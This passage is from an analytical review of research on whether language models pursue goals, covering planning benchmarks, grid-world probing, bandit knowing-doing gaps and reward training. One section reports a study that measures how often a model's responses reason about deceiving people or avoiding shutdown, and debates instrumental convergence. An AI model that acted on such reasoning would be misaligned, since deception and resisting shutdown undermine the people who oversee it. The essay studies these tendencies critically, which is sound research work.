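A high total cost could mean that the model missed the problem or that it saw the problem and handled it badly. Comparing the model with a policy that knows the hidden conditions would not separate these. Deb and Krishnan's reference policy sees only the weekly information that the model sees. It keeps a running probability for each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest from a short list of actions. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores all the signs. The skill score places the model between them:

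skill = (C_rule − C_model) / (C_rule − C_reference)

where each C is a total cost. In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Its skill score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26, so it recovered about a quarter of what the signs were worth. The other $1,607 is roughly the price of failing to make good use of them.

Deb and Krishnan ran each model once on each of 50 scenarios, and another language model checked whether the written reasons named the real problem. The last two columns give the share of weeks with a real problem in which demand exceeded the available stock. The first of these columns covers weeks in which the model named the problem, and Deb and Krishnan call this share the knowing-doing rate.

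| Model | Problems detected | Mean skill score | Scenarios cheaper than the rule | Ran out, problem named | Ran out, problem not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% | 11% |

The models were about equally good at spotting problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed widely. On average, Grok and DeepSeek did worse than a rule that ignores every sign, even though they named problems slightly faster than the other two models.

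The knowing-doing rate explains little of this difference. Grok had the lowest rate but a negative skill score. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had named the problem, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to handle. A shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier, and the rate doesn't include money wasted on too much protection. The rate is highest, at 34 to 43%, in scenarios where port congestion lasts for several weeks while demand rises.

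The individual runs are more informative. In the scenario above, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed the congestion but later stopped ordering by sea because it had 104 units in transit. Those units were stuck in that congestion, and it finished with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek made the opposite mistake when a canal closed for two weeks. It locked in its freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 units when it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. Its skill score in that scenario was −1.45.

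Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures come from control rather than perception. This is mostly convincing, but a model can name a problem and still be wrong about how it will develop. The reference policy knows the true probability that congestion will start or persist, while the models get only a verbal description of the conditions. If a model names the congestion but mistakenly expects it to clear next week, the knowing-doing rate counts any resulting shortage as a failure to act, even though the cause was a mistaken belief.

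In the block tasks, Everitt and colleagues compared each model with what its own measured skills allowed. The skill score in STOCKTAKE instead compares the model with a policy that simulates hundreds of futures, and nobody tested whether the models could do anything similar. Counting trapped stock as available looks like a planning error, and we have no reason to suspect that Claude was indifferent to running out. So the study supports part of the immature-planner reading, since models in mid-2026 still planned badly over many weeks. Earlier work found the knowing-doing gap in much simpler bandit tasks, where a model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

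### How long a task current models can complete

Weak control in one simulated business doesn't mean that models are weak planners in general. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, but warns against taking the exact figure literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

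According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these figures measure the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work unattended. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check whether a model has succeeded. The human testers had little background on the tasks, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to an experienced one's. Models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

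Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the benchmark.

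In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds models weaker at judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who did not consider any of them useful.

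Even with these caveats, a 12-hour software task requires many steps that matter only because of what they lead to. A model that finds a bug, writes a test for it and then checks that the fix works is choosing means to an end, although someone else supplied that end.

### From assigned goals to a model's own preferences

The block tasks somewhat support the immature-planner reading, because they show that a model can have a skill and be given an explicit goal that needs it, yet not use the skill fully. Poor results therefore may not reflect a lack of ability, and a model that makes little effort toward an outcome it prefers may still have that outcome as a goal.

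But this gives the immaturity explanation only limited support, because using a skill partially is very different from showing no detectable use of it. GPT-4 got over 70% of the way from random choices to what its skills allowed, while the incentive experiment found no reliable improvement in writing when it led to preferred outcomes. These results aren't on the same scale, since the incentive experiment compared ordinary writing with other ordinary writing, not with chance. Still, immaturity alone doesn't easily explain why a model would plan fairly well for assigned goals but show no detectable improvement for outcomes it prefers.

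Success on long tasks makes it harder to explain means-ends gaps by immature instrumental reasoning. If models can carry out hours of software work for a goal in the prompt, they have the general ability to find means to an end. Immaturity could still plausibly explain failures on problems that are long and uncertain, as in STOCKTAKE, or that depend on judgement models still lack, but not failures where a model only has to write a better essay.

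A defender of the immature-planner reading could reply that the planner works only on goals that appear in the prompt. A model can read an assigned goal there, but it would have to recall its own preference and recognise it as relevant. That could be a real limitation, like the one the medical study found with beliefs. But the fault would then lie in the connection between the planner and the preferences, and preferences that never reach the planner are not functioning as goals. The remaining disagreement is about whether they would start to guide behaviour if they were connected to the planner.

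Neither study can show whether models have goals of their own, because both tested only goals that the researchers assigned. A model with no goals of its own could get a GD of 1, and so could a model with strong goals that don't conflict with building towers. A low GD is just as ambiguous, since it could come from a model that isn't pursuing anything very hard or from one that is pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly.

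## A grid-world agent whose beliefs, values and actions were measured separately

A model that falls short of an assigned goal may be wrong about its situation, want something other than the goal, or fail to turn what it knows and wants into the right action. A single performance score doesn't show which. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure these possible causes separately in a grid world, a small map of squares and walls where a program can compute the best move from every position. Both used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights are public, so researchers can examine its activations as well as its moves.

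### Finding the way to a visible goal

In the earlier study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the researchers drew each grid in text characters, showing the model its own position, the walls and the goal. They instructed the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time (up, down, left or right). The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes, and the model made ten attempts at each.

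The agent's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. It made no mistakes in open rooms, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the goal made no reliable difference. An agent that habitually headed in one direction would have failed these tests, so this agent's moves must depend on where the goal is.

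gpt-oss-20b did much worse when the researchers hid each square until the model came near it. It retraced its steps, ran into walls and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked and headed for known dead ends. In their written reasoning, both models focused on the next step and largely ignored where they had already been. This looks like poor planning. Indifference to the goal seems an unlikely explanation, since gpt-oss-20b went almost straight to goals it could see in small grids.

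### A key with nothing to open

In one layout, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.6% of its moves on the way to the key were optimal. Fetching the key is clearly a means to reaching the goal, but the prompt told the model to go to the key first if a door blocked the path. The result therefore shows that the model can carry out a two-step plan it was given, not that it can come up with one.

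The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the model's moves, 97.2% were optimal, but 75% of the others went towards the key. We might expect about half to go towards it by chance, since every move that isn't blocked ends one step nearer to the key or one step farther from it.

A third layout had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key, but with about 100 runs of each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

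The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained what keys are for even when there was no door. In either case, the key attracted the model without being a means to anything. Similarly, a model might say it values hard work just because people approve of it. But association can't fully explain the behavior. A simple habit of collecting keys would have operated just as often without the door, but the model took the key every time it needed it and only 17% of the time when it didn't.

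### A map and a plan in the activations

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. A simpler probe, limited to a weighted sum of the activations, was right 39.1% of the time, so the map does not seem to be stored in a simple form. The best probe placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions, but it decoded walls only vaguely.

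A move that is suboptimal on the true grid might still be optimal on the map decoded from the model. The researchers worked out the best moves on the decoded maps and found that 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal there. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers infer that many apparent failures come from mistaken beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

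This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. About 87% of the moves were optimal on the true grid, so the true grid explained the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did. The decoded map is evidently a poor copy of whatever the model was acting on, and an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look right by chance. In the densest mazes, where the model made the most mistakes, the decoded map explained only 37.4% of them.

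Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from just before the model's written reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from just after. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations gave better predictions. Using them, the probe got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, though a less naive guesser would beat 0.1% because paths through a grid often continue in the same direction. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. As it reasons, the model seems to replace a rough picture of the whole grid with a decision about the next step.

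### Splitting regret into two parts

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model's moves fit what it believes and values. The researchers used one fixed 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. The grid has 39 squares the model can enter and 142 possible states, each a combination of the model's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. They recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. At every step, the prompt showed the current grid but no earlier moves. For each decision, they recorded the move the model made after reasoning and the move it gave when forced to answer without reasoning.

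Probes supplied the beliefs, in the form of a probability for each of the 142 states. For the values, Okcu and colleagues gave every state s a number g(s), computed from the activations, and assumed that the model tends to choose moves that lead to states with a higher g:

P(a | s) = exp(g(s_a)) / Σ exp(g(s_a′))

Here s_a is the state that move a leads to, and the sum runs over all four moves. They then chose the values that made the model's actual moves most likely. This method again assumes noisy rationality, so a consistent mistake can show up as a preference.

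With beliefs and values in hand, they calculated the expected regret of each move, written Δ. This is how much worse the move is, on average over the states the model might be in, than the best move in each of those states. It has two parts:

Δ = R + I

R, the belief-action gap, is the value the agent loses by not taking the best move given its belief. I is the value it loses by not knowing the state.

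Suppose the model's belief gives a 60% chance that it is directly below the key and a 40% chance that it is directly to the left of it. Reaching the key is worth 5, and any other square is worth 0. Going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 = 3, and going right has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the model knew where it was, it could always reach the key and get 5. Now suppose it goes right:

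R = 3 − 2 = 1
I = 5 − 3 = 2
Δ = 1 + 2 = 3

If the model had gone up, R would have been 0, even if it was actually to the left of the key and the move didn't help. R therefore doesn't penalise a model for reasonable moves based on mistaken beliefs. If the estimates of belief and value are right, R measures the means-ends gap in a single decision.

### What changed after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities before and after reasoning. The table shows averages for all 3,194 decisions, for the 2,465 in which every probe was correct both times, and for the 762 made in states absent from the probes' training data. Entropy measures how widely the decoded belief is spread across states.

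| Decisions | Belief-action gap R | Value of knowing the state I | Expected regret Δ | Entropy of the decoded belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.681 → 0.582 | 1.494 → 2.085 |
| Every probe correct | 0.514 → 0.288 | 0.163 → 0.266 | 0.676 → 0.554 | 1.106 → 1.811 |
| States new to the probes | 0.316 → 0.199 | 0.384 → 0.472 | 0.700 → 0.670 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

Across all decisions, R fell by 43% after reasoning, while the value of I rose by almost half. The moves became more consistent with the decoded beliefs even though those beliefs became less definite. A drop in R is expected under the immature-planner reading, because reasoning gives the model a chance to work out which move serves its goal. The medical study found something similar when a model's own probability estimate appeared in the prompt.

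But the size of the drop is hard to trust, because a vaguer belief can lower R by itself. In the example, suppose the decoded belief changes from 60/40 to 50/50 and the model still goes right. Up and right are now equally good, so R falls from 1 to 0 and I rises from 2 to 2.5, though neither the move nor the values have changed. Something like this may have happened in the experiment, because the probes became much worse at locating the model after it had reasoned. In new states, their accuracy on the model's exact square fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after, and their accuracy to within one step fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. Accuracy on whether the model had the key, and on whether the door was open, fell from 100% to just under 90%.

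Restricting the comparison to decisions where the probes were correct doesn't remove this problem, because the beliefs still became more spread out in that subset. Scoring the moves from before and after reasoning against the same beliefs and values would help.

A further weakness is that Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the same kind of moves that R then evaluates. Before reasoning, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of moves from states left out of the fit, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the fitted values barely predict a model's moves, many of those moves will look like mistakes, and R will be high whatever the model was doing. After reasoning, the figure was 45.2%, still less than half, so part of the fall in R may reflect a better fit. The better fit could still come from a real improvement in planning, because choices that follow regularly from a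 model's values are easier to fit.

### Correct reports and wrong moves

Okcu and colleagues also report evidence that doesn't depend on R. They picked out three decisions in which the model had tried to walk into a wall, then asked it whether that direction was blocked. Each time, the model correctly answered yes. These cases resemble Broome's man who stays in the burning hotel. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it was, so it is hard to think of a goal in this grid that the move would serve.

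Three cases are very few, and the reports came from separate queries. As Okcu and colleagues say, the reports could include information that the model did not use in its original decision. A question about a wall directs the model to look for one, so the cases show that the model could identify the wall from the prompt, but not that it had done so before it moved.

They also tracked the model's preferred move during its reasoning, by interrupting the text at many points and forcing an answer. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 46 of the decisions, they also asked the model at each point whether each side had a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times there, but any of the six reports changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 cases. The model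 went from an optimal move to a suboptimal one 161 times, and all six reports stayed correct through 66 of those changes.

So the model can switch to a worse move without losing track of its immediate surroundings. But none of the six questions was about the route to the goal, and a mistaken belief about the route could lead a model to a bad move even when its beliefs about nearby walls were correct. The reports helped predict when the model was about to abandon an optimal move, which suggests that errors in its beliefs account for some of the bad moves.

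In a separate test, on a grid of four rooms, Okcu and colleagues used the model's activations to fit value functions to its own moves. These functions predicted 45.4% of the model's moves in the test set. When they used the same activations but replaced the model's moves with optimal ones, the fitted values predicted 96.0% of the optimal moves. They conclude that the activations contain a clearer ranking of moves than the model acts on. A simpler explanation is that the activations encode position, and the value function learned which positions are good from the optimal moves used to fit it. The result shows that the activations contain enough information to choose good moves, but the model may not have represented the values of the squares at all.

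### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

To find out what controls the model's moves, if not the information present in it, Okcu and colleagues changed its written reasoning. In one experiment, they took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the model's reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. On average, the model then gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the move that the borrowed reasoning had originally led to, and 13 to 17% to the move it had originally made with that prompt. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning hardly reduced its effect.

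In another experiment, they inserted one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always changed its answer when it had given its original move less than 70% probability, and it changed its answer 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the answer in 9.6% of cases overall.

Edits to the activations did much less. Okcu and colleagues edited the last 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reasoning, where a probe could estimate fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same size. Swapping in a small part of the activations from a decision with a different preferred move never produced that move. Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens produced it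 in 20.8% of cases at the network layer where this worked best. Similarly, in a preliminary test in the earlier grid study, replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else affected the model's moves only when the researchers did it at every layer at once.

The experiments leave open whether the model plans in its written text and makes little use of what its activations represent. The probe at this site detected how decided the model was, which may not be the same information as which move it preferred. The activation edits also left the rest of the reasoning in place, often more than a thousand tokens, and the model could still draw on it. The text edits changed the activations too, and the inserted sentence told the model which move to make. Okcu and colleagues had no edit that was already known to work on this model, and they say that their failures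 don't show that the represented information has no effect.

The text edits are clearer evidence about planning. The model still had the right grid in its prompt, but it often followed reasoning about a different position or accepted a one-sentence assertion. A reliable planner would have checked the suggested move against the grid. The results fit a planner that relies heavily on written steps and doesn't always check them, but a model trained to continue text may also just tend to agree with what it appears to have written.

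### An assigned goal in a small world

Together, the two studies support part of the immature-planner reading. The model could fetch a key in order to open a door, which is hard to explain if it couldn't pursue an end at all. It also made bad moves when its prompt contained the information needed for a better one, and sometimes when it could report that information correctly. So a bad choice of means doesn't show that the end is missing. Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements alone do not identify the cause of each failure.

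As in the block tasks, though, the researchers assigned the goal, so the results offer little evidence about whether the model has goals of its own. The closest thing to such a goal is the useless key, which nobody asked the model to collect. It influenced some of the model's moves, but only as something to walk towards, and getting it took no other steps. The rest of the evidence concerns one small model in simple grids, and the regret figures come from a single layout. The number of these mistakes might fall with a stronger model or rise with a harder task.

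## What outcome-based training changes

The grid-world model sometimes walked into a wall even though it could correctly report that the wall was there. If such mistakes come from an immature planner, they should become rarer with outcome-based training. This is reinforcement learning that rewards a checkable result, such as a correct answer or a won game, and ignores wording and style. Developers use it widely to train models that reason before they answer.

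### One choice between buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out the right action and then takes a different one. Their main task was a bandit problem with 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons. Each press gives a random reward, with an average that depends on the button and is unknown to the model. The model has 50 presses, sees a record of earlier ones, and has to collect as much reward as it can. It must divide its presses between the button that has given the best rewards so far and buttons that might turn out to be better.

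A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule. It gives every button a score, which is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and presses the button with the highest score:

score(a) = average reward from a + √(2 ln t / N(a))

Here t is the number of presses so far and N(a) is the number of those presses that were on button a. The bonus shrinks as a button gets more presses. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

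In one game, Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, had pressed blue four times and green seven times. From the rewards the model listed, the scores should have been roughly:

blue: 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6
green: 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6
any other button: infinite

The model was instructed in its prompt to follow a rule that required pressing an untried button before pressing blue or green again. Blue and green should have had nearly equal scores, because green's better record and blue's larger bonus almost cancel out. The model miscalculated their scores as 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, but correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite score. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green.

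### Correct scores and greedy presses

Schmied and colleagues ran 64 games with this model and counted its reasoning as correct if the scores it calculated ranked the right button highest. They give the share of correct reasoning as 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix, and the shares in their breakdown add up to 90%. In the breakdown from the version published in 2026, 21.6% of all presses followed correct reasoning and were optimal. Another 58.1% followed correct reasoning but were greedy, meaning that the model pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. So after correct reasoning, the model made the optimal choice about 24% of the time and the greedy choice about 64% of the time. Stronger wording in the prompt, including a hint that an infinite score always beats a finite one, made little difference.

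These figures mostly reflect one kind of mistake, which is avoiding untried buttons. Greedy and optimal presses differ only while some button is untried, and a model that avoids an untried button on one press faces the same choice on the next. In other runs with ten buttons, the 27B model tried only about 65% of them and had mostly stopped trying new ones after ten presses. When Schmied and colleagues made it press every button once at the start, it came close to matching the upper-confidence-bound rule, so it could use information about rewards once it had it.

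"Knowing" also overstates what the model did in the example. Before pressing the button, the model wrote in its reasoning that green had the highest score, which was false. It had already given the untried buttons an infinite score, which was enough to rule green out despite its errors on blue and green. The failure was therefore in the reasoning, not between a correct conclusion and the action. This still fits the immature-planner reading, because the prompt supplied both the goal and the method.

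Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, had a different problem. When one button appeared many times in the record, it tended to press that button again, even if the button had earned low rewards. It did this in 96% of cases, compared with 14% for the 27B model. Copying the most common action makes little use of the rewards, so the assigned goal of earning as much as possible seems to have had little influence on the smaller model's choices.

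Google released the Gemma 2 models in mid-2024, and they are far weaker than current ones. Schmied and colleagues found similar biases in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which also date from 2024. The exact percentages probably don't apply to newer models, but in the stock-management study, models in 2026 could still diagnose a problem correctly and then place bad orders.

### After reward training

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models on their own reasoning. A model wrote a short rationale and pressed a button, and training raised the probability of rationales and presses that earned more reward. The researchers drew the training games from a pool of 512 bandits and tested the models on others.

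The training made the 2B model explore more. With ten buttons, the share it tried rose by 12 percentage points, after an initial fall. For both models, training generally narrowed the gap between the reward they earned and the reward from always pressing the best button, although the 2026 version reports a setting in which the 9B model had done better before training. In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75.

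After training, the model also copied less. When one button appeared up to ten extra times in the record, the share of presses that copied it fell from 70% to 35%. Most of the shift went to buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far, whose share rose from 8% to 35%. The share for the best button so far rose only from about 22% to 30%. Some of the new presses were probably useful exploration, and others may simply have been less predictable. The training clearly weakened the copying habit, but these figures don't show how much better the model became at pursuing reward.

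Without written reasoning, the 2B model after reward training barely matched the untrained 2B model with written reasoning. Doubling the space for reasoning during training brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. As in the grid world, much of the planning seems to take place in the written reasoning.

Schmied and colleagues claim in their abstract that reward training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. Only the 27B model took the test that compares the scores a model calculates with the buttons it presses, because the smaller models struggled to calculate the scores, and only the smaller models received reward training. They inferred the narrower gap from the trained models' better exploration and higher rewards.

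### The same probe after training on another task

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a before-and-after comparison in *PaperGuide*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer questions about scientific papers by searching them with tools. Each model first imitated example runs that began with a written plan. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and the plans that led to them, with each plan's reward depending on how confidently the model had written it.

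The researchers then gave the 7B model a version of the bandit test with three buttons, over 64 games of 50 presses.

| Model | Reasoning correct | Best button pressed, when reasoning was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.7% | 41.6% |
| PaperGuide-7B | 16.5% | 50.3% |

The trained model acted on its correct reasoning more often, even though its training did not include bandit games. But the comparison uses only roughly 440 presses for the original model and 530 for the trained one, many of them from the same games, and Wang, Huang and colleagues give no margins of error. Random presses would have been right a third of the time, so the original model was not far above chance. Both models also reasoned correctly less than a third of the time, which suggests that they had trouble with the test itself.

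Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from the rewards. The example runs had already taught the model to write a plan and follow it, and the researchers didn't give the bandit test to a model that had only imitated those runs. In their main experiments, a standard method that rewarded only the final answer lowered the 3B model's accuracy on one set of questions from 22.2% to 19.7%. During that training, the model became more confident in its wrong answers and less confident in its right ones. Rewarding outcomes therefore doesn't reliably improve how a model uses its knowledge.

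### Instrumental subgoals at 16 points in training

Some researchers worry that outcome-based training will make models pursue means that nobody assigned. Staying switched on, gaining resources and avoiding interference would help with almost any goal, so a capable agent might seek them whatever its goal is. This idea is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow replies that agents with different goals may have reason to pursue different means.

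In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for instrumental subgoals at 16 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model whose intermediate versions are public. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is outcome-based training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios that give a model a task and test whether it responds with reasoning about, for example, deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 1, and the researchers flagged those that scored at least 0.5.

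| Point in training | Responses flagged, of 76 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training on example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 200 of reward training | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final release | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

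Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise and a later fall. The intervals are wide because one scenario changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. Most of the rise came before reward training began. The peak at step 200 is only six scenarios above the rate at the start of reward training, and it could easily be noise, since the rates at steps 175 and 275 were 34.2% and 38.2%, neither above the starting rate. The fall is better supported, because the rate dropped from 38.2% to 11.8% over reward training and the intervals for those two rates don't overlap.

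The researchers' own tests compare the final model with the one after supervised training. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for the two tests, while the text gives 0.009 and 0.02 without explaining the difference. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the tests were one-sided, covering only a fall in the rate. Allowing for a change in either direction would double the p-values, raising the largest to 0.06. In the larger 32B model, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised training to 22.4% in the final release.

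The choice of judge is a bigger problem. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses, and it agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 68.75% of them. But a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with GPT-4o 68.3% of the time. At the supervised and final checkpoints, the agreement rate exactly matched the share of responses GPT-4o left unflagged. Gemini seems to have flagged almost nothing, in which case the whole trend depends on GPT-4o's scores alone.

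Part of the fall may also have a simpler cause. The researchers cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, and a reasoning model can use that many before it reaches an answer. If the model's reasoning became longer during reward training, GPT-4o may have received fewer complete answers from the later versions.

Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. For OLMo 3, the evidence best supports the view that outcome-based training made the model's responses show such pursuit less often. Earlier preference training had raised the rate, so a comparison of finished models could easily have missed the drop.

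### Skill at a task and readiness to express a subgoal

Reward training improved the use of means on the bandit test and reduced instrumental reasoning in the OLMo results. These findings need not conflict, because the bandit test measures skill in pursuing a goal that the prompt assigns, while InstrumentalEval measures how readily a model writes about certain means, most of which its developers would not want it to use.

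Greater skill could lead to fewer flagged responses. A good planner may see that it can finish a task without deceiving anyone, or may have learned a rule against deception. A poor planner may write about deception because the prompt suggests it. The researchers counted 41 of the 76 prompts as having a harmful tone and 44 as presenting people as obstacles. Rewarding correct mathematics or working code also does little to teach a model about avoiding shutdown.

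The fall is therefore weak evidence about whether OLMo 3 has goals. A model that had its own goals and was getting better at planning might write about these means more often, so the result fits the absent-goal reading slightly better. However, Alparslan and colleagues point out that the model may have become less likely to express such reasoning while still engaging in it as much as before. They add that even a flagged response doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal.

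### A better planner or a new goal

Suppose reward training closed a means-ends gap completely. On the immature-planner reading, the model had the goal all along and learned to reason from it, while on the absent-goal reading, training gave it the goal. Both readings fit the result, because training rewards behaviour, and a change in either the planner or the goal could produce the same behaviour.

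The bandit study contains an example of how this could happen. In one version of the training, Schmied and colleagues added a reward of 1 whenever the model pressed an untried button. The share of buttons the 2B model tried rose from about 50% to 70%, and it earned more overall. It may have learned that trying new buttons provides useful information, or it may have acquired a preference for new buttons, so that what the researchers intended as a means became an end. The share of buttons tried can't distinguish these possibilities, but the last press of a game could, because information is no longer useful then. A planner seeking the largest total would normally press the best button it knew, while a model that favoured new buttons would still press an untried one if any were left.

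A model may not need a goal to close the gap either. Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B model to imitate 32,000 games played by the upper-confidence-bound rule, and it then performed about as well as the rule, even when the examples contained only button presses and no reasoning. This training taught the model which button the rule would press, without rewarding it for earning more.

The same problem would affect an attempt to train away the null result on effort. Researchers could reward a model for writing better essays whenever a good essay would save more lives. The model would probably learn this, and its effort would then match its elicited utilities. But this would show only that training can connect effort to an outcome, not that the model wanted the outcome before training.

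One argument for the immature-planner reading is that outcome-based training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. Alparslan and colleagues cite research suggesting that such training makes existing solutions more likely and changes fairly small parts of the network. If so, improvement after training is a sign that the model already had the competence but rarely used it. This inference is reasonable for skills but harder to extend to goals. A model could also have had a slight tendency to pursue some outcome before training, and if training made that tendency much stronger, it would be unclear whether to call the resulting goal old or new.

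We also can't assume that models come to want whatever earned them reward. Wang and colleagues, who studied which tasks models choose, point out that models tend to avoid tedious tasks even though developers often reward them for doing such tasks. Some other dislikes, such as an aversion to work on real estate, have no obvious origin in training. This evidence is limited, though, because rewarding a model for doing a tedious task well is not the same as rewarding it for choosing that task over another.

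### Training that leaves the utilities alone

A more informative result would be that training on unrelated tasks makes a model's choices serve the utilities it had already reported. In the opening example, the model's utilities imply that it should choose A about 84% of the time, but it chooses A only 50%. Suppose developers then train it on mathematics, with no questions about the good outcome or how to reach it. If it now chooses A 84% of the time, the training can't have directly taught it to want that outcome or to choose A. The most likely explanation is that its planner improved and began to use preferences it already had.

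The comparison has to use the utilities from before the training, because a gap can also close when the utilities change and the behaviour does not. If the training made the model indifferent between the two outcomes, its utilities would predict that it chooses A 50% of the time. Its unchanged behaviour would match that prediction perfectly, although it had learned nothing about means. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) examines how models implicitly learn complex reward functions during reinforcement learning, so a shift in the utilities is a real possibility.

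Nobody seems to have published such a test, though the literature on training is large and one may exist. Schmied and colleagues leave even the transfer of bandit skills to new kinds of bandit for future research. The PaperGuide comparison comes closest, since the model trained on scientific papers and then improved on bandits, but the prompt supplied the goal in the bandit test. Economists have related tests of whether a set of choices is consistent with any stable preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no study has yet applied them to models trained with certain newer methods that allow circular preferences. Passing those tests would show that a trained model's choices are consistent, but not that they serve the utilities it reported before training.

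## Whether errors become more consistent as models grow

If models have goals and are getting better at planning, their behaviour should become more consistent as they become more capable. Instrumentality loss fell as exam scores rose, which fits this prediction. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the opposite: the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. The evidence was a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by how well a single fixed goal explained each one's behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. However, the survey measured people's impressions, and people may find an institution incoherent simply because it does many things.

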